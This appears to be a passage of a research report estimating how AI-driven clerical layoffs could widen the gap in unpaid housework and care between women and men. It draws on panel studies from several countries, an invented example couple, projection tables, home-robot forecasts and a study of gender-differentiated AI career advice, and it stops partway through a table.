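The two German rows differ because the women held different jobs from the men. Before the layoff, the women earned about €26,600 a year, against €36,700 for men, and did about a third of their work part time. People with lower pay and shorter hours usually lose a smaller share of their earnings, which hides some of the difference between the sexes. Illing and colleagues therefore estimated the probability p that someone with each woman's pay, hours, industry and experience would be a man, and weighted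 her by p/(1 − p). A woman with a p of 0.8, for example, counts four times. With these weights, women lost about €11,900 a year and men €9,400.

The unweighted row is the better guide for clerical workers because it reflects the jobs women actually hold. Nearly 40% of the displaced German women were office employees or salespeople. A typical clerk would therefore lose about the same share of her pay as her husband would of his, and less money in total. The weighted row applies to a wife whose job resembles a man's, such as a full-time technician.

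Women's working hours changed more than the unweighted earnings suggest. After the layoff, women spent about 15 more days a year in "mini-jobs", which are exempt from tax and social security contributions and for most of the period paid at most €400 a month. Men hardly took any. Many women who had worked full time moved to part-time jobs, which men rarely did. Five years after the layoff, men's full-time wages were about 7% below those of similar men who had kept their jobs, while women's, after weighting, were about 14% below those of similar women who had kept theirs. Moves to part-time jobs, other industries and lower-paying employers explain only about a quarter of the gap in daily wages.

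Shorter hours in a new job could prolong the extra housework. If Anna replaced her 35-hour job with a 20-hour one, she would lose 15 paid hours a week. At the American rate of 11 minutes of housework per lost paid hour, she would do almost 3 extra hours of housework a week for as long as she stayed part time.

In Denmark, the probability of unemployment rose by 14.2 percentage points for women and 9.8 for men over the first two years after job loss. The gap was largest among workers with little formal training, and small or absent among those with vocational or higher education. The gap closed in the fourth year, but Danish women exposed to Chinese textile imports had lower earnings for years. Their whole industry was declining, which is closer to what clerical workers may face than the closure of one factory.

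Mai and Horn conclude that American women lose less than men in the long run, but this holds in dollars and not as a share of earlier pay. Women lost an average of $1,298 a quarter and men $1,830, but because women earned less to begin with, both lost 11% of their earlier pay. When the researchers weighted the women to resemble the men and held industry, earlier pay and local conditions constant, women without children lost 13 percentage points more of their earnings than men without children, and mothers lost about 2 points more than fathers. The American data therefore match the German finding for women without children but differ from it for mothers.

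### Mothers of babies and mothers of schoolchildren

After losing their jobs, German mothers of very young children lost about 60% of their earlier earnings, while fathers of young children lost less than other men. Mothers' losses were much smaller if the child was at least three, the age when German children typically start kindergarten. Among parents of teenagers, the gap between women and men had largely disappeared. Only about 1,000 of the 31,806 displaced women had a child under seven, so the figure for mothers of very young children comes from a small group.

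Children also widened the gap in Denmark. Women's unemployment risk rose 33% more than men's in households without children, and 80% more in households with them. Ivandic and Lassen estimate that the earnings gap would have been half as large if small children had affected men and women equally.

American mothers of children under three also lost the most. But mothers of school-age children did better than women without children, and some ended up earning more than comparable women who had kept their jobs. The women who gained had earned less than their partners and found a new job within the same quarter. Men and women who were out of work for longer both had large, lasting losses.

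Anna earns less than Mark and has a seven-year-old, so by these figures she would do well if she found another job within weeks. But the records do not show why someone left a shrinking firm. Some of the women who started a new job immediately had probably resigned to take a better one, which would make losing a job look like an advantage.

The comparison groups may also exaggerate the contrast between the two countries, because neither the German nor the American team matched workers by their children's ages. Many mothers cut their hours after a birth and work more as the child grows, whether or not they lose a job. This could inflate both the losses of German mothers with babies and the gains of American mothers with schoolchildren. Mai and Horn suggest that the contrast also arises because most American women work full time and may return to work faster, while many German women work part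 time and may turn to childcare instead.

### Looking for work from home

For *Unemployed*, Rao (2016) interviewed unemployed American professionals and their spouses and observed some of the families at home. Couples treated a husband's unemployment as an urgent problem and organised family life around his job search. Unemployed wives also looked for work, but they fitted the search around housework and children, and their husbands told them there was no hurry.

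One of the men, whom Rao calls Todd Baron, had earned about five times as much as his wife, a part-time teacher. After two months she gave him an ultimatum because she thought he was not looking hard enough. Lisa Brozek, a chief operating officer, had earned about twice as much as her husband, yet he urged her to take her time and work out what she wanted to do, even if it paid less. However, the Barons had three young sons and had used up much of their savings during an earlier spell of unemployment. The Brozeks had no children living with them and nearly $100,000 in savings, so money could explain the difference between these two couples as well as gender does. All the families in Rao's study were middle class, and many clerical workers could not afford a leisurely search.

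A Brookings analysis of the American Time Use Survey for 2013–18 found that unemployed fathers spent about 40 more minutes a day looking for work than unemployed mothers did. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on caregiving, so hours of care alone do not explain the gap. Care could still interrupt the search or confine it to school hours, and the caregiving figure excludes cooking and cleaning.

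A survey in Germany that regularly texted unemployed people between 2017 and 2019 found that men spent an average of 94 minutes a day looking for work and women spent 76. The gap was 9 minutes among men and women with similar backgrounds. Among parents of children under about 15, mothers spent 22 minutes a day less than fathers.

Men and women differed much more in the jobs they wanted. Illing and colleagues looked at the forms that displaced workers fill in at the employment agency, where about 98% of men said they wanted only full-time work, compared with 67% of women and 42% of mothers with a child of 15 or under. Even among parents who had lost similar jobs, mothers were 26 percentage points less likely than fathers to want only full-time work. Women were also slightly less willing to commute far or move.

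Other evidence suggests that search effort is not the main problem. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Gender Differences in Job Search* (Stephenson, 2024) uses an American survey in which women searched more intensively than men but received about the same number of offers. Their best offers also had lower pay, shorter hours and fewer benefits. These findings cover women as a whole, not only unemployed mothers, so they do not contradict the time-use figures. But they show that an extra hour of searching may improve a woman's job prospects less than a man's. Unemployed mothers may search less partly because they expect fewer suitable offers.

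### Does care leave women less time to retrain?

Seo and Chung argue that unpaid care leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI, but they propose this as part of a theory and do not measure it. For people who still have jobs, average hours only weakly support the claim, because American men and women do nearly the same total amount of work. Before the layoff, Anna does 53 hours of paid and unpaid work a week and Mark does 50. The claim is stronger for couples with equal paid hours. If Anna also did 40 hours of paid work, she would have 8 fewer free hours a week than Mark.

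After a layoff, Anna would have enough time for a part-time course. Even if she took on 14 more hours of unpaid work, 21 hours from her old job would still be free. But she could be unable to attend if, for example, classes run after school closes and she has cancelled the after-school club to save money.

The claim is consistent with the 2007–09 recession, when American men spent more of their lost work hours on education than women did. But Aguiar and colleagues did not establish whether care work explained the difference.

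Seo and Chung also give reasons unrelated to time. Women tend to rate their own competence with AI lower than men do and to see more risk in using it. In one study they cite, British evaluators shown identical AI-assisted CVs were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. If employers react the same way, a free evening for an AI course would help Anna less than it would help Mark.

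### Does the other partner work more?

Economists have studied how wives respond to their husbands' layoffs more than how women recover from their own. Stephens estimated in 2002 that wives' extra work, the added-worker effect, replaced about a quarter of the income their husbands lost. If Mark lost his $1,120 a week, Anna would have to earn another $280 to replace a quarter of it. At $20 an hour, she would have to work 14 more hours a week on top of her 35.

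If Anna lost her job, Mark could replace a quarter of her $700 with about 6 hours of overtime at his higher wage, but German data suggest that he would not. Illing and colleagues found no added-worker effect for either sex, and the partner's earnings fell slightly after a layoff. They think this is because many couples work in the same industry or firm, so the event that causes one partner's layoff also hurts the other. Their sample includes only couples in which both partners were already in the labour force, so it would miss a wife who takes her first job in years, which is the response other researchers have found most often.

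Japanese wives whose husbands became unemployed were more likely to take on more paid work, but they handed over little of the unpaid work. Murakami's *Changes in Family Life Resulting from the Unemployment of the Husband* used a yearly survey of women who were aged 24 to 34 in 1993. Among wives without a job, 26% had started work by the survey after their husband became unemployed, compared with 14% of wives whose husbands stayed with the same employer. Among wives who already had jobs, 43% increased their hours, compared with 32%. Most unemployed husbands did more housework than before, but the typical amount remained very small.

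The Japanese numbers are only descriptive. The sample contains few unemployed husbands, includes some who resigned, and leaves out couples who divorced within the year. The median husband's annual income fell by about 400,000 yen, while wives' incomes hardly rose despite their new jobs. Families mainly coped by saving less.

### Separation and bargaining power

A husband's layoff raises a couple's risk of separating slightly more than a wife's does. *Gender norms and partnership dissolution following involuntary job loss in Germany* (Tyagi, Eibich and Skirbekk, 2024) found that the risk of separating within three years rose by 2.2 percentage points after the man lost his job and 1.6 points after the woman did. The exception was men who already did more at home. Whether the man came from East or West Germany made no clear difference.

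Most couples stay together, but the possibility of separation may still affect how they divide the work. A wife whose earning power has fallen would find it harder to live alone, which could weaken her position when she asks her husband to do more. The evidence for this is thin. In Foster and Stratton's Australian data, a dismissal changed housework only as much as the loss of paid hours would predict, but they studied only the first year.

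### How a temporary loss could become a lasting one

Suppose Anna takes over the school run and the cooking after her layoff. She has less uninterrupted time for job applications and looks only for jobs that end by 3 p.m. She finds one with fewer hours and lower pay, so paying for the club again makes little sense. Mark has stopped doing what he used to do in the evenings, and two years later the arrangement seems normal. Researchers have evidence for only some of these steps.

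| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Losing a job increases a woman's unpaid work | Panel studies in four countries support this |
| The extra unpaid work limits her search | Mothers search less and want shorter hours, but no study here isolates the extra work as the cause |
| A limited search leads to fewer hours or lower pay | German women's stated preferences explain part of the gap in pay |
| Fewer paid hours keep her unpaid work high | British women still did an extra hour of housework a week two to ten years after a layoff |

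The weakest step in the argument is the claim that extra unpaid work limits the job search. German workers usually tell the employment agency what jobs they want soon after they learn of the layoff, before a new routine at home has formed. Mothers who ask for part-time work at that point are probably responding to care they were already doing. Poor job prospects could also lead to more unpaid work, because a woman who receives few good offers has more time at home and less reason to pay for help.

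Extra unpaid work does not seem to trap women at home after a job loss. Danish women caught up with men within four years, although small children held them back at first. British women with progressive views took on as much unpaid work as other women but were more likely to return to paid work.

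## Which households would take on the most extra unpaid work, and how much?

Among couples, the largest measured increase is for wives who give up paid work altogether, which adds nearly 10 hours a week to their housework. If AI displaced three wives for every husband, the gap in unpaid work between spouses would widen by about 5 hours a week in the average affected couple. Averaged over all two-earner couples, even a large wave of layoffs would widen the gap by only a few minutes. Single mothers may take on more extra work than any of these couples, but the panel studies of housework don't include them.

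### Three displaced wives for each husband

In Gough and Killewald's American panel, when a wife became unemployed, she did 6.39 more hours of housework a week and her husband did 1.55 fewer, which widened the gap between them by 7.94 hours. When a husband became unemployed, he did 3.19 more hours and his wife did 1.29 fewer, which narrowed the gap by 4.48 hours.

Suppose AI displaces three wives for each husband. The average change across four such couples is:

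(3 × 7.94 − 1 × 4.48) / 4 = 4.8 hours a week

The women in these couples do an average of 4.5 more hours of unpaid work, and the men do about 20 minutes less. The gap therefore widens almost entirely because women do more. It would stay the same only if AI displaced about 1.8 husbands for every wife.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Both partners had jobs, and only one of them loses theirs.
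- The person who loses the job stays unemployed and keeps looking for work.
- Couples respond as American couples did between 1979 and 2007.
- Only housework changes, because the survey question does not cover childcare.
- AI creates no new jobs and leaves everyone else's hours and pay as they were.

The 4.48-hour figure does not quite fit the first assumption because it includes husbands whose wives had no job. When the wife worked full time, a husband's unemployment narrowed the gap by 4.9 hours. Using that figure instead lowers the average from 4.8 hours to 4.7.

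### Spreading the change over all couples

According to the ILO figures that United Nations University reports, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's in high-income countries are in the category most exposed to AI. Suppose a fifth of those jobs disappear, and that husbands and wives in two-earner couples hold them as often as other workers do. Then 1.92% of wives and 0.70% of husbands lose their jobs, and the average gap widens by:

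0.0192 × 7.94 − 0.0070 × 4.48 = 0.12 hours, or about 7 minutes a week

That is about 1.5% of the average American gap of 8.1 hours, and probably too little for a survey of 6,100 people to detect. The layoffs behind it would still be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 76.0 million employed women and 85.3 million employed men in 2024. Based on the ILO's estimates of the shares of women and men in the most exposed jobs, losing a fifth of those jobs would put about 1.5 million women and 0.6 million men out of work in the United States. Their combined number is ten times the number of corporate job cuts that Goldman Sachs attributes to AI since May 2023.

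The average change is small because nothing changes in about 97 couples out of 100. The gap widens by nearly 8 hours in roughly two couples out of 100 and narrows in fewer than one. If every job in the category disappeared, the average gap would widen by 36 minutes.

Losses on this scale have not happened yet. The number of Americans working full time in office and administrative support rose from 12.17 million in 2024 to 12.81 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*.

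### Different responses to a layoff

The next table keeps the same layoffs but changes how couples respond. The first three columns are in hours a week, and the last is in minutes.

| How couples respond | Wife loses job | Husband loses job | Average affected couple | All two-earner couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American estimates | +7.9 | −4.5 | +4.8 | +7 |
| American, but displaced wives leave the labour force | +11.3 | −4.5 | +7.4 | +11 |
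| American, in proportion to 2025 housework | +8.0 | −6.2 | +4.5 | +7 |
| 28 European countries | +4.4 | −2.2 | +2.8 | +4 |
| German pattern (American figures swapped) | +4.5 | −7.9 | +1.4 | +2 |
| Britain, including people already back at work | +1.7 | −1.6 | +0.9 | +1 |

The second row assumes that every displaced wife stops looking for work and then behaves like the wives in the American panel who were keeping house. It is an upper limit because some of those wives had left their jobs to do more at home.

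The third row adjusts for the age of the data. In 1993–2007, an unemployed wife's extra hours equalled a third of the 19.1 hours the average wife did, and an unemployed husband's equalled 46% of the 7.0 hours the average husband did. Applying those percentages to the 16.7 and 11.1 hours that American women and men spent on household activities in 2025 raises the estimate of the husband's extra hours. The overall result barely changes, because most of the people losing jobs in the example are wives.

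The European row uses the survey by van der Lippe and colleagues. The British Sociological Association's summary of that research, *Women do more housework than men even when their partners are unemployed*, reports that the housework gap narrows by only around two hours when the man is unemployed, because his partner also does over an hour more. It also reports that men whose partners had jobs did no more housework than men whose partners were unemployed. The estimate of an extra hour for women depends on holding the man's paid hours constant. Without that restriction, a husband's unemployment narrows the gap by about 3.8 hours, and the average affected couple's gap widens by 2.4 hours instead of 2.8.

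The German row swaps the two American figures, which matches the direction of Voßemer and Heyne's result but not its size. The gap still widens, because three wives lose jobs for each husband who does.

The choice of study affects the estimate more than sampling error does. If the errors in the four American coefficients are independent, the 4.8 hours could plausibly be between 4.0 and 5.6. The estimates in the table range from 0.9 to 7.4.

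Foster and Stratton's Australian estimates do not show that men do less housework after losing a job, although *Work-life balance*, UNSW BusinessThink's article about the research, describes homes where this happens. If a husband's layoff had no effect on the gap, and a wife's layoff had the effect estimated for American couples, the gap would widen by an average of 6.0 hours among affected couples and 9 minutes across all two-earner couples.

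### Different people losing jobs

The ratio of three wives to each husband is approximate. Women held 8.59 million of the 12.17 million full-time office and administrative jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or 2.4 women for each man. The ratio for all clerical workers is probably higher, because this count excludes part-time workers. Among the workers whom Manning and colleagues consider both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, women outnumber men by about 6 to 1.

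| Who loses jobs | Wives per husband | Average affected couple, American estimates | Average affected couple, figures swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women equally | 1.0 | +1.7 hours | −1.7 hours |
| Full-time office staff | 2.4 | +4.3 | +0.8 |
| The ILO's most exposed category | 2.7 | +4.6 | +1.2 |
| Workers least able to adapt | 6.1 | +6.2 | +2.7 |

The gap narrows only if AI displaces as many husbands as wives and couples respond as the German couples did. This is a real possibility, because men and women are about equally exposed to AI on the OECD's index. If AI removed mainly graduate jobs, German couples might share housework a little more equally.

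The ratios also assume that displaced men and women are equally likely to live with a partner, but the people affected so far may often not have one. Dominski and colleagues found that for each standard deviation rise in an occupation's AI exposure between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of American workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to other occupations, and by about 10% among those without a degree. The decline was in office support, especially customer service. Many people of that age have no children and do not live with a partner, so there is less unpaid work for them to take on.

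### Childcare, new jobs and time

Leaving out childcare could change the result for parents more than any other assumption. In Hennecke and Pape's German study, the childcare gap narrowed by about 12.5 hours a week when the father was unemployed and the mother had a job. In other German data, mothers' childcare did not change systematically after their own layoffs.

If American parents responded in the same way, a husband's layoff would narrow the gap by about 17 hours instead of 4.5, while a wife's would still widen it by 7.9 hours. With three displaced wives for each displaced husband, the gap would widen by an average of 1.7 hours per affected family, not 4.8. But if a mother's layoff shifted childcare as much as a father's does, the average would be 11.1 hours. No study yet shows whether the true average is closer to 1.7 or 11.1 hours.

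The example also treats everyone as unemployed for the whole year. If each person found an equivalent job after six months, the yearly averages would halve, to 2.4 hours in affected couples and less than 4 minutes across all couples.

New jobs could offset even more, depending on who gets them. When ten wives are displaced from their jobs, the gaps in their households widen by a total of about 79 hours a week. If seven wives who had been keeping house took jobs in a growing field such as health care, and their housework changed as the American estimates imply, the gaps in their households would narrow by the same total. The national average gap would then be unchanged, even though it had widened in ten households and narrowed in seven.

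### Single mothers

The panel studies by Gough and Killewald, Voßemer and Heyne, and Foster and Stratton all follow couples, so they provide no estimate for single mothers. About 1.6 of an unemployed wife's 6.4 extra hours replace housework that her husband stops doing. A single mother already does that work herself, so if she otherwise responded to unemployment like a wife, she would add about 4.8 hours.

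Her loss of income could push the figure much higher. Anna, the invented payroll clerk, and her husband Mark spend $180 a week on an after-school club and prepared meals. The table compares them with two other households that buy the same services, and assumes that unemployment benefit replaces 60% of the lost pay.

| Who loses the job | Income before | Income after | Fall | Club and meals as a share of income after |
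|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, married to Mark | $1,820 | $1,540 | 15% | 12% |
| Anna, if she were a single mother | $700 | $420 | 40% | 43% |
| A wife who earns Mark's wage, with a husband who earns Anna's | $1,820 | $1,372 | 25% | 13% |

Few people could spend 43% of their income on a club and prepared meals. If Anna were single, she would probably give up both and do 14 more hours of unpaid work a week. She would then have to find someone to look after her child whenever an interview fell outside school hours, whereas a married woman can ask her husband to come home early.

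However, a single mother may spend less time out of work. Manning and colleagues cite research in which people with little wealth had to accept worse jobs after a layoff. A single mother is under the most pressure to do so because she has no second wage. She may take an evening or weekend job within weeks and do nearly as much paid work as before, but no longer be able to afford the help she used to buy.

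Her extra hours do not affect the gap within any couple, because no man in her household does more or less unpaid work as a result, but they add to the average gap between women and men. A projection based only on couples will miss those hours.

### Couples that rely on the clerical wage

When the wife earns more than her husband, her layoff reduces the household's income more. In the last row of the table, the couple's income falls by 25%, compared with 15% for Anna and Mark. The relative-resources theory also implies a larger increase in her housework, because her share of the couple's earnings falls to zero from 62% rather than from 38%.

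Many clerical workers probably earned more than the wives in the study behind the American estimates, whose median earnings were $21,750 a year in 1993–2007 at 2009 prices, counting wives with no earnings. Women working as secretaries and administrative assistants earned an average of $42,709 in 2023, or about $30,000 at 2009 prices, according to Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive*. Losing that much could add more unpaid work than the 6.4 hours in the example.

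The husband's working hours should matter too, because a husband who works part time or not at all has time to share the extra work. Gough and Killewald did not estimate how a wife's unemployment affects such couples, because too few husbands in their data worked less than full time and those who did were unusual. The closest evidence comes from the English lockdown, when mothers who had earned more than their partners still did more childcare and housework than fathers in the same position.

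Men also lose clerical jobs, and about 3 in 10 full-time office workers are men. When a husband loses his job, how much the gap narrows depends on whether his wife works for pay. In the American data, it narrowed by about 5 hours when she did, but by only 2.7 when she was a homemaker.

### Older clerical workers

Among working women, those in their late fifties and sixties are the most likely to have office and administrative support jobs. In 2025, 14.0% of working American women aged 35 to 44 had these jobs, compared with 17.8% of those aged 55 to 64 and 18.4% of those aged 65 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex*. The average age of secretaries and administrative assistants is 47.3, according to Data USA, while the median age of all workers in 2024 was 42.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'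 *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*.

The American coefficients do not cover the oldest of these women, because couples left the sample once either partner passed 60. *Time devoted to home production and retirement in couples* fills part of the gap with data on German couples. It finds that retirement and layoffs caused by plant closures increase a person's own housework by similar amounts, for men and women alike. When a wife stops work, her husband's housework falls by much less than hers rises. A husband's retirement has no statistically significant effect on his wife's housework.

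Older women who lose their jobs may take on no more housework per week than younger ones, but they may do it for much longer. A 35-year-old who is out of work for six months and does 6.4 extra hours a week does about 166 extra hours. At the same rate, a 58-year-old who never finds another job does about 2,300 by 65. She is also more likely to have a parent who needs care.

If her husband has already retired, though, both of them are at home, so the time-availability theory doesn't predict that she will do more unpaid work than he does. Any remaining difference would have to come from habit, skill or gender norms.

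### Low-income, Black and Hispanic families

A low-income family probably buys few prepared meals and no cleaning, so it has little paid help to replace after a layoff. It may instead depend on a grandmother for childcare. If a mother loses her job and takes over the childcare from the grandmother, her unpaid work rises, but the total across the two households may hardly change. Surveys that cover one household at a time would record only the mother's increase.

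Gough and Killewald's main results held for Black couples and for couples without degrees. Latino and immigrant couples differed only when the man lost his job, in which case the woman's housework fell by more than his rose. When the woman lost her job, the couple's total housework rose, as it did in other groups. So these data give no reason to expect clerical layoffs to increase housework less among Latina women, though the number of cases was small.

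Black and Hispanic women may be less likely than white women to lose secretarial jobs. In 2019, secretaries and administrative assistants were less racially and ethnically diverse than the average American worker, according to *Administrative Professionals Day Facts* from NJBIA, a New Jersey employers' association. They also had lower earnings and less education. Those figures do not cover customer service, where Dominski and colleagues found the sharpest fall in young workers.

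### Same-sex couples

The estimates above all come from different-sex couples. A same-sex couple has no gap between a woman's hours and a man's, and norms about husbands and wives offer less guidance about who should cook. Time availability and relative resources still apply, so the partner who loses a job would probably take on more of the unpaid work.

Couples made up of two women are also more likely than other couples to include someone in an exposed job. If each woman has a 9.6% chance of working in the ILO's most exposed category and each man a 3.5% chance, the chance that at least one partner does is 18.3% for two women, 12.8% for a woman and a man, and 6.9% for two men. These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that people with same-sex partners choose the same occupations as everyone else and that one partner's occupation does not affect the other's.

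### Countries that do clerical work for others

In poorer countries, fewer women have jobs that AI could do. The ILO's March 2026 brief estimates that generative AI could affect 41% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. In the ILO's 2025 index, the figures were 34% and 11% (UN News, 2025). UN News also reports that the gap between women's and men's exposure is largest in Europe and Central Asia, where many women do clerical work and employers have adopted digital technology widely.

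The Philippines is an exception among middle-income countries. Many Filipinos answer calls and process records for companies abroad, and the ILO finds that over 40% of women's employment in the Philippines is exposed to AI, as in Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A Filipino call-centre worker could lose her job because a foreign company has adopted AI, even if firms in Manila have not.

Worldwide, 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's are in the category most exposed to AI. If a fifth of these jobs disappeared and couples everywhere responded as American couples do, the average gap in unpaid work within two-earner couples would widen by about 3 minutes a week, less than half the increase for high-income countries.

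But the American response is a poor guide to many of these countries. Turkish men do less than 8 hours of unpaid work a week, so a Turkish wife who loses her job can take over little from her husband. Her extra hours would mostly be new work, or work that a daughter, a grandmother or a paid helper used to do. Where middle-class families often employ domestic workers, a clerk who is laid off may let her helper go and do more of the unpaid work herself. The helper, who is likely to be much poorer, then loses her wage.

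## What could reduce or enlarge the shift?

Machines that took over nearly half of all housework would narrow the gap in unpaid work between women and men by far more than AI layoffs are likely to widen it, but the machines on sale in 2026 cannot do most of the work. Advice from AI models may push households towards a traditional division of labour. Among public policies, cheap childcare has the best evidence on mothers' employment, which it has raised in some places but not in others.

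### What experts expected from machines

The best-known forecast comes from Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*. Between September 2020 and June 2021, they asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan what share of the time spent on 17 domestic tasks could be taken over by AI within five and ten years. Each expert answered alone, then saw a summary of the other answers with anonymous explanations, and all but eight revised at least some of their estimates.

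| Task | Share of time, five years | Share of time, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| All 17 tasks, average | 27% | 39% |

The experts' ten-year automation estimates averaged 44% for housework and 28% for care. They were told to consider only what was technically possible, but they mostly explained the low care figures with doubts that parents would accept a machine looking after a child and worries about privacy and the child's development.

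The forecast also depended on who made it. Individual experts' averages ranged from 9% to 72%. British men expected more automation than British women (46% against 38%), while Japanese men expected slightly less than Japanese women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in such jobs do almost no housework and see little demand for machines that do it.

If AI took over 44% of every housework task, American women would save about 7.3 of the 16.7 hours they spend on household activities each week, and men about 4.9 of their 11.1. The gap between women and men in those activities would shrink from 5.6 hours to 3.1, although women would still do 60% of the remaining work. By comparison, losing a fifth of the jobs most exposed to AI would widen the average couple's gap by about 7 minutes.

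### Home robots and AI assistants in 2026

The five-year forecasts reached their target dates between late 2025 and mid-2026, and they look too high for manual tasks. Makers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to the industry federation's release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Most were household machines, mainly robot vacuum cleaners and mops. Makers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots, all intended for commercial use, and many humanoids still need a remote human operator.

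The closest thing to a general household robot is 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). The company planned to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X staff will help remotely with tasks the robot cannot manage, but that the company has not specified which ones. In July, Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

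Renting the robot costs Anna and Mark about $115 a week, roughly the price of five hours of a cleaner's time at $22 an hour. While Anna has her job, the robot is worth renting if it saves her at least six hours a week. If she is laid off and values an hour of her free time at $5, it would have to save her 23 hours. A family that has just lost a wage is therefore among the least likely to automate its housework.

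AI assistants have spread much faster than robots because they don't need a physical body. They can plan meals, compare prices and fill in forms, so the forecast for shopping is easier to believe. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who start using ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used each household's browsing from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful it would find a chatbot, then compared households with high and low predicted use.

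Adopting ChatGPT did not change the time households spent on productive online tasks, such as research, education and job search, but it raised leisure's share of browsing by about 30 percentage points. Blank and colleagues infer that households got roughly twice as much done per hour on the productive tasks and spent the time they saved on leisure. This inference depends on a model, because they could not see what people produced. Their estimate also implies that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, which is suspiciously large. The data exclude phones and offline activity, and they are for whole households, so they don't show whether wives or husbands saved the time. Richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster, and the gap grew over the period.

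### Would people use a cooking robot?

Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, asked 4,951 married people to imagine preparing their family's meals. They could do all the work themselves, ask their spouse to help, pay a person or use a robot. Each person judged three scenarios with different prices, wages and time savings. People were only about 15 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when it was the cheapest way to save time, compared with the 100 points expected if cost were all that mattered.

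The researchers treat this reluctance as a hidden tax. In their model, the cost of saving an hour is:

perceived cost = price × (1 − δ) / hours saved

Here δ is negative for people who dislike the robot. If the robot costs $6 an hour, saves one hour of work for each hour of use, and δ is −20, using it for an hour feels like paying $126. A subsidy covering two thirds of the price lowers that to $42, which is still more than the $20 Anna earns in an hour.

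In the simulations, such a subsidy persuaded only 2% of people to use the robot. Another 22% to 29% would have used it anyway, and the rest refused it with or without the subsidy. Women valued the robot more than men did, probably because they do more of the cooking. These results reflect opinions about a machine that hardly anyone has used, in a country where under 2% of households use a housekeeping service. Demand could therefore grow once people's neighbours own a robot.

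### From saved hours to paid jobs

*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many women could enter paid work if British and Japanese households automated all the housework and care they could. The researchers matched 19 unpaid tasks to paid occupations that involve similar work, then used existing estimates of the probability that machines could replace each occupation. They treated that probability as the share of time saved, so a 60% probability would cut a one-hour task to 24 minutes.

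Applied to national time diaries, the scores implied time savings of 50% to 60%. On an average weekday, a Japanese woman aged 20 to 59 would save up to 3.5 hours and a British woman up to 3. Men would save about 1 hour in Japan and 1.5 in Britain. The researchers then counted the people without jobs who would have enough free time for paid work. Up to 9.3% of Japanese women and 5.8% of British women would, but mostly for part-time jobs. Only about 2% of Japanese women and 0.5% of British women would have enough for a full-time job. Women in their thirties would rarely free a whole working day, because young children need care throughout the day.

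Hertog and colleagues call these figures upper limits because they assumed that every household buys the technology whatever it costs, and that everyone without a job would take one if they had time. They add in The Conversation that people might prefer to use the freed time to study, rest or sleep. The automation scores are another weakness, since a 60% chance that machines could replace a cook does not mean they would do 60% of the cooking.

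The simulation also measures only how many women would be free to work. That matters for a mother who has stayed out of paid work because of her children, but a displaced clerk already has the free hours and lacks a job opening.

### Appliances and rising standards

Electric appliances saved time. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the time British people spent on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell sharply between the 1920s and the 2000s, partly because habits changed. Hertog and colleagues cite a study of 17 rich countries by Cavalcanti and Tavares, which found that more women joined the labour force as appliances became cheaper.

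But women who stayed at home saved much less time. Joann Vanek calculated in 1974 that American housewives without paid jobs did about 55 hours of housework a week in the 1960s, slightly more than the 52 hours of the 1920s. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained this partly by rising standards. Families with a washing machine changed their clothes more often, and housewives took back laundry they had once sent out or paid another woman to do. Time spent shopping also grew as factories took over making food and clothes. The comparison is imperfect, because by the 1960s many more wives had jobs and those still at home probably had more young children. Still, it suggests that a robot vacuum might give a clerk at home cleaner floors but little more leisure.

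Lower pay may also lead households to buy fewer labor-saving machines. In Japan, households where the woman earns more are more likely to own a dishwasher, while the man's income makes no such difference, according to research that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite. The pattern doesn't appear for air conditioners or computers. If women's earnings determine whether a family buys machines that save women's time, a wife's layoff leaves the family with less money for them and her with less influence over whether to buy them.

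### Career advice from AI models

A displaced clerk may well ask a chatbot what to look for in her next job. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested whether the advice depends on the user's sex in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. In their main experiment, they put 80,000 queries about job negotiations to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupations, and differed only in their first names and pronouns. The queries didn't mention children or a partner.

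Each model suggested a target salary and ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models gave the item higher priority for women, and one below 1 means higher priority for men.

| Item to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
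| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares in the company | 0.61 |

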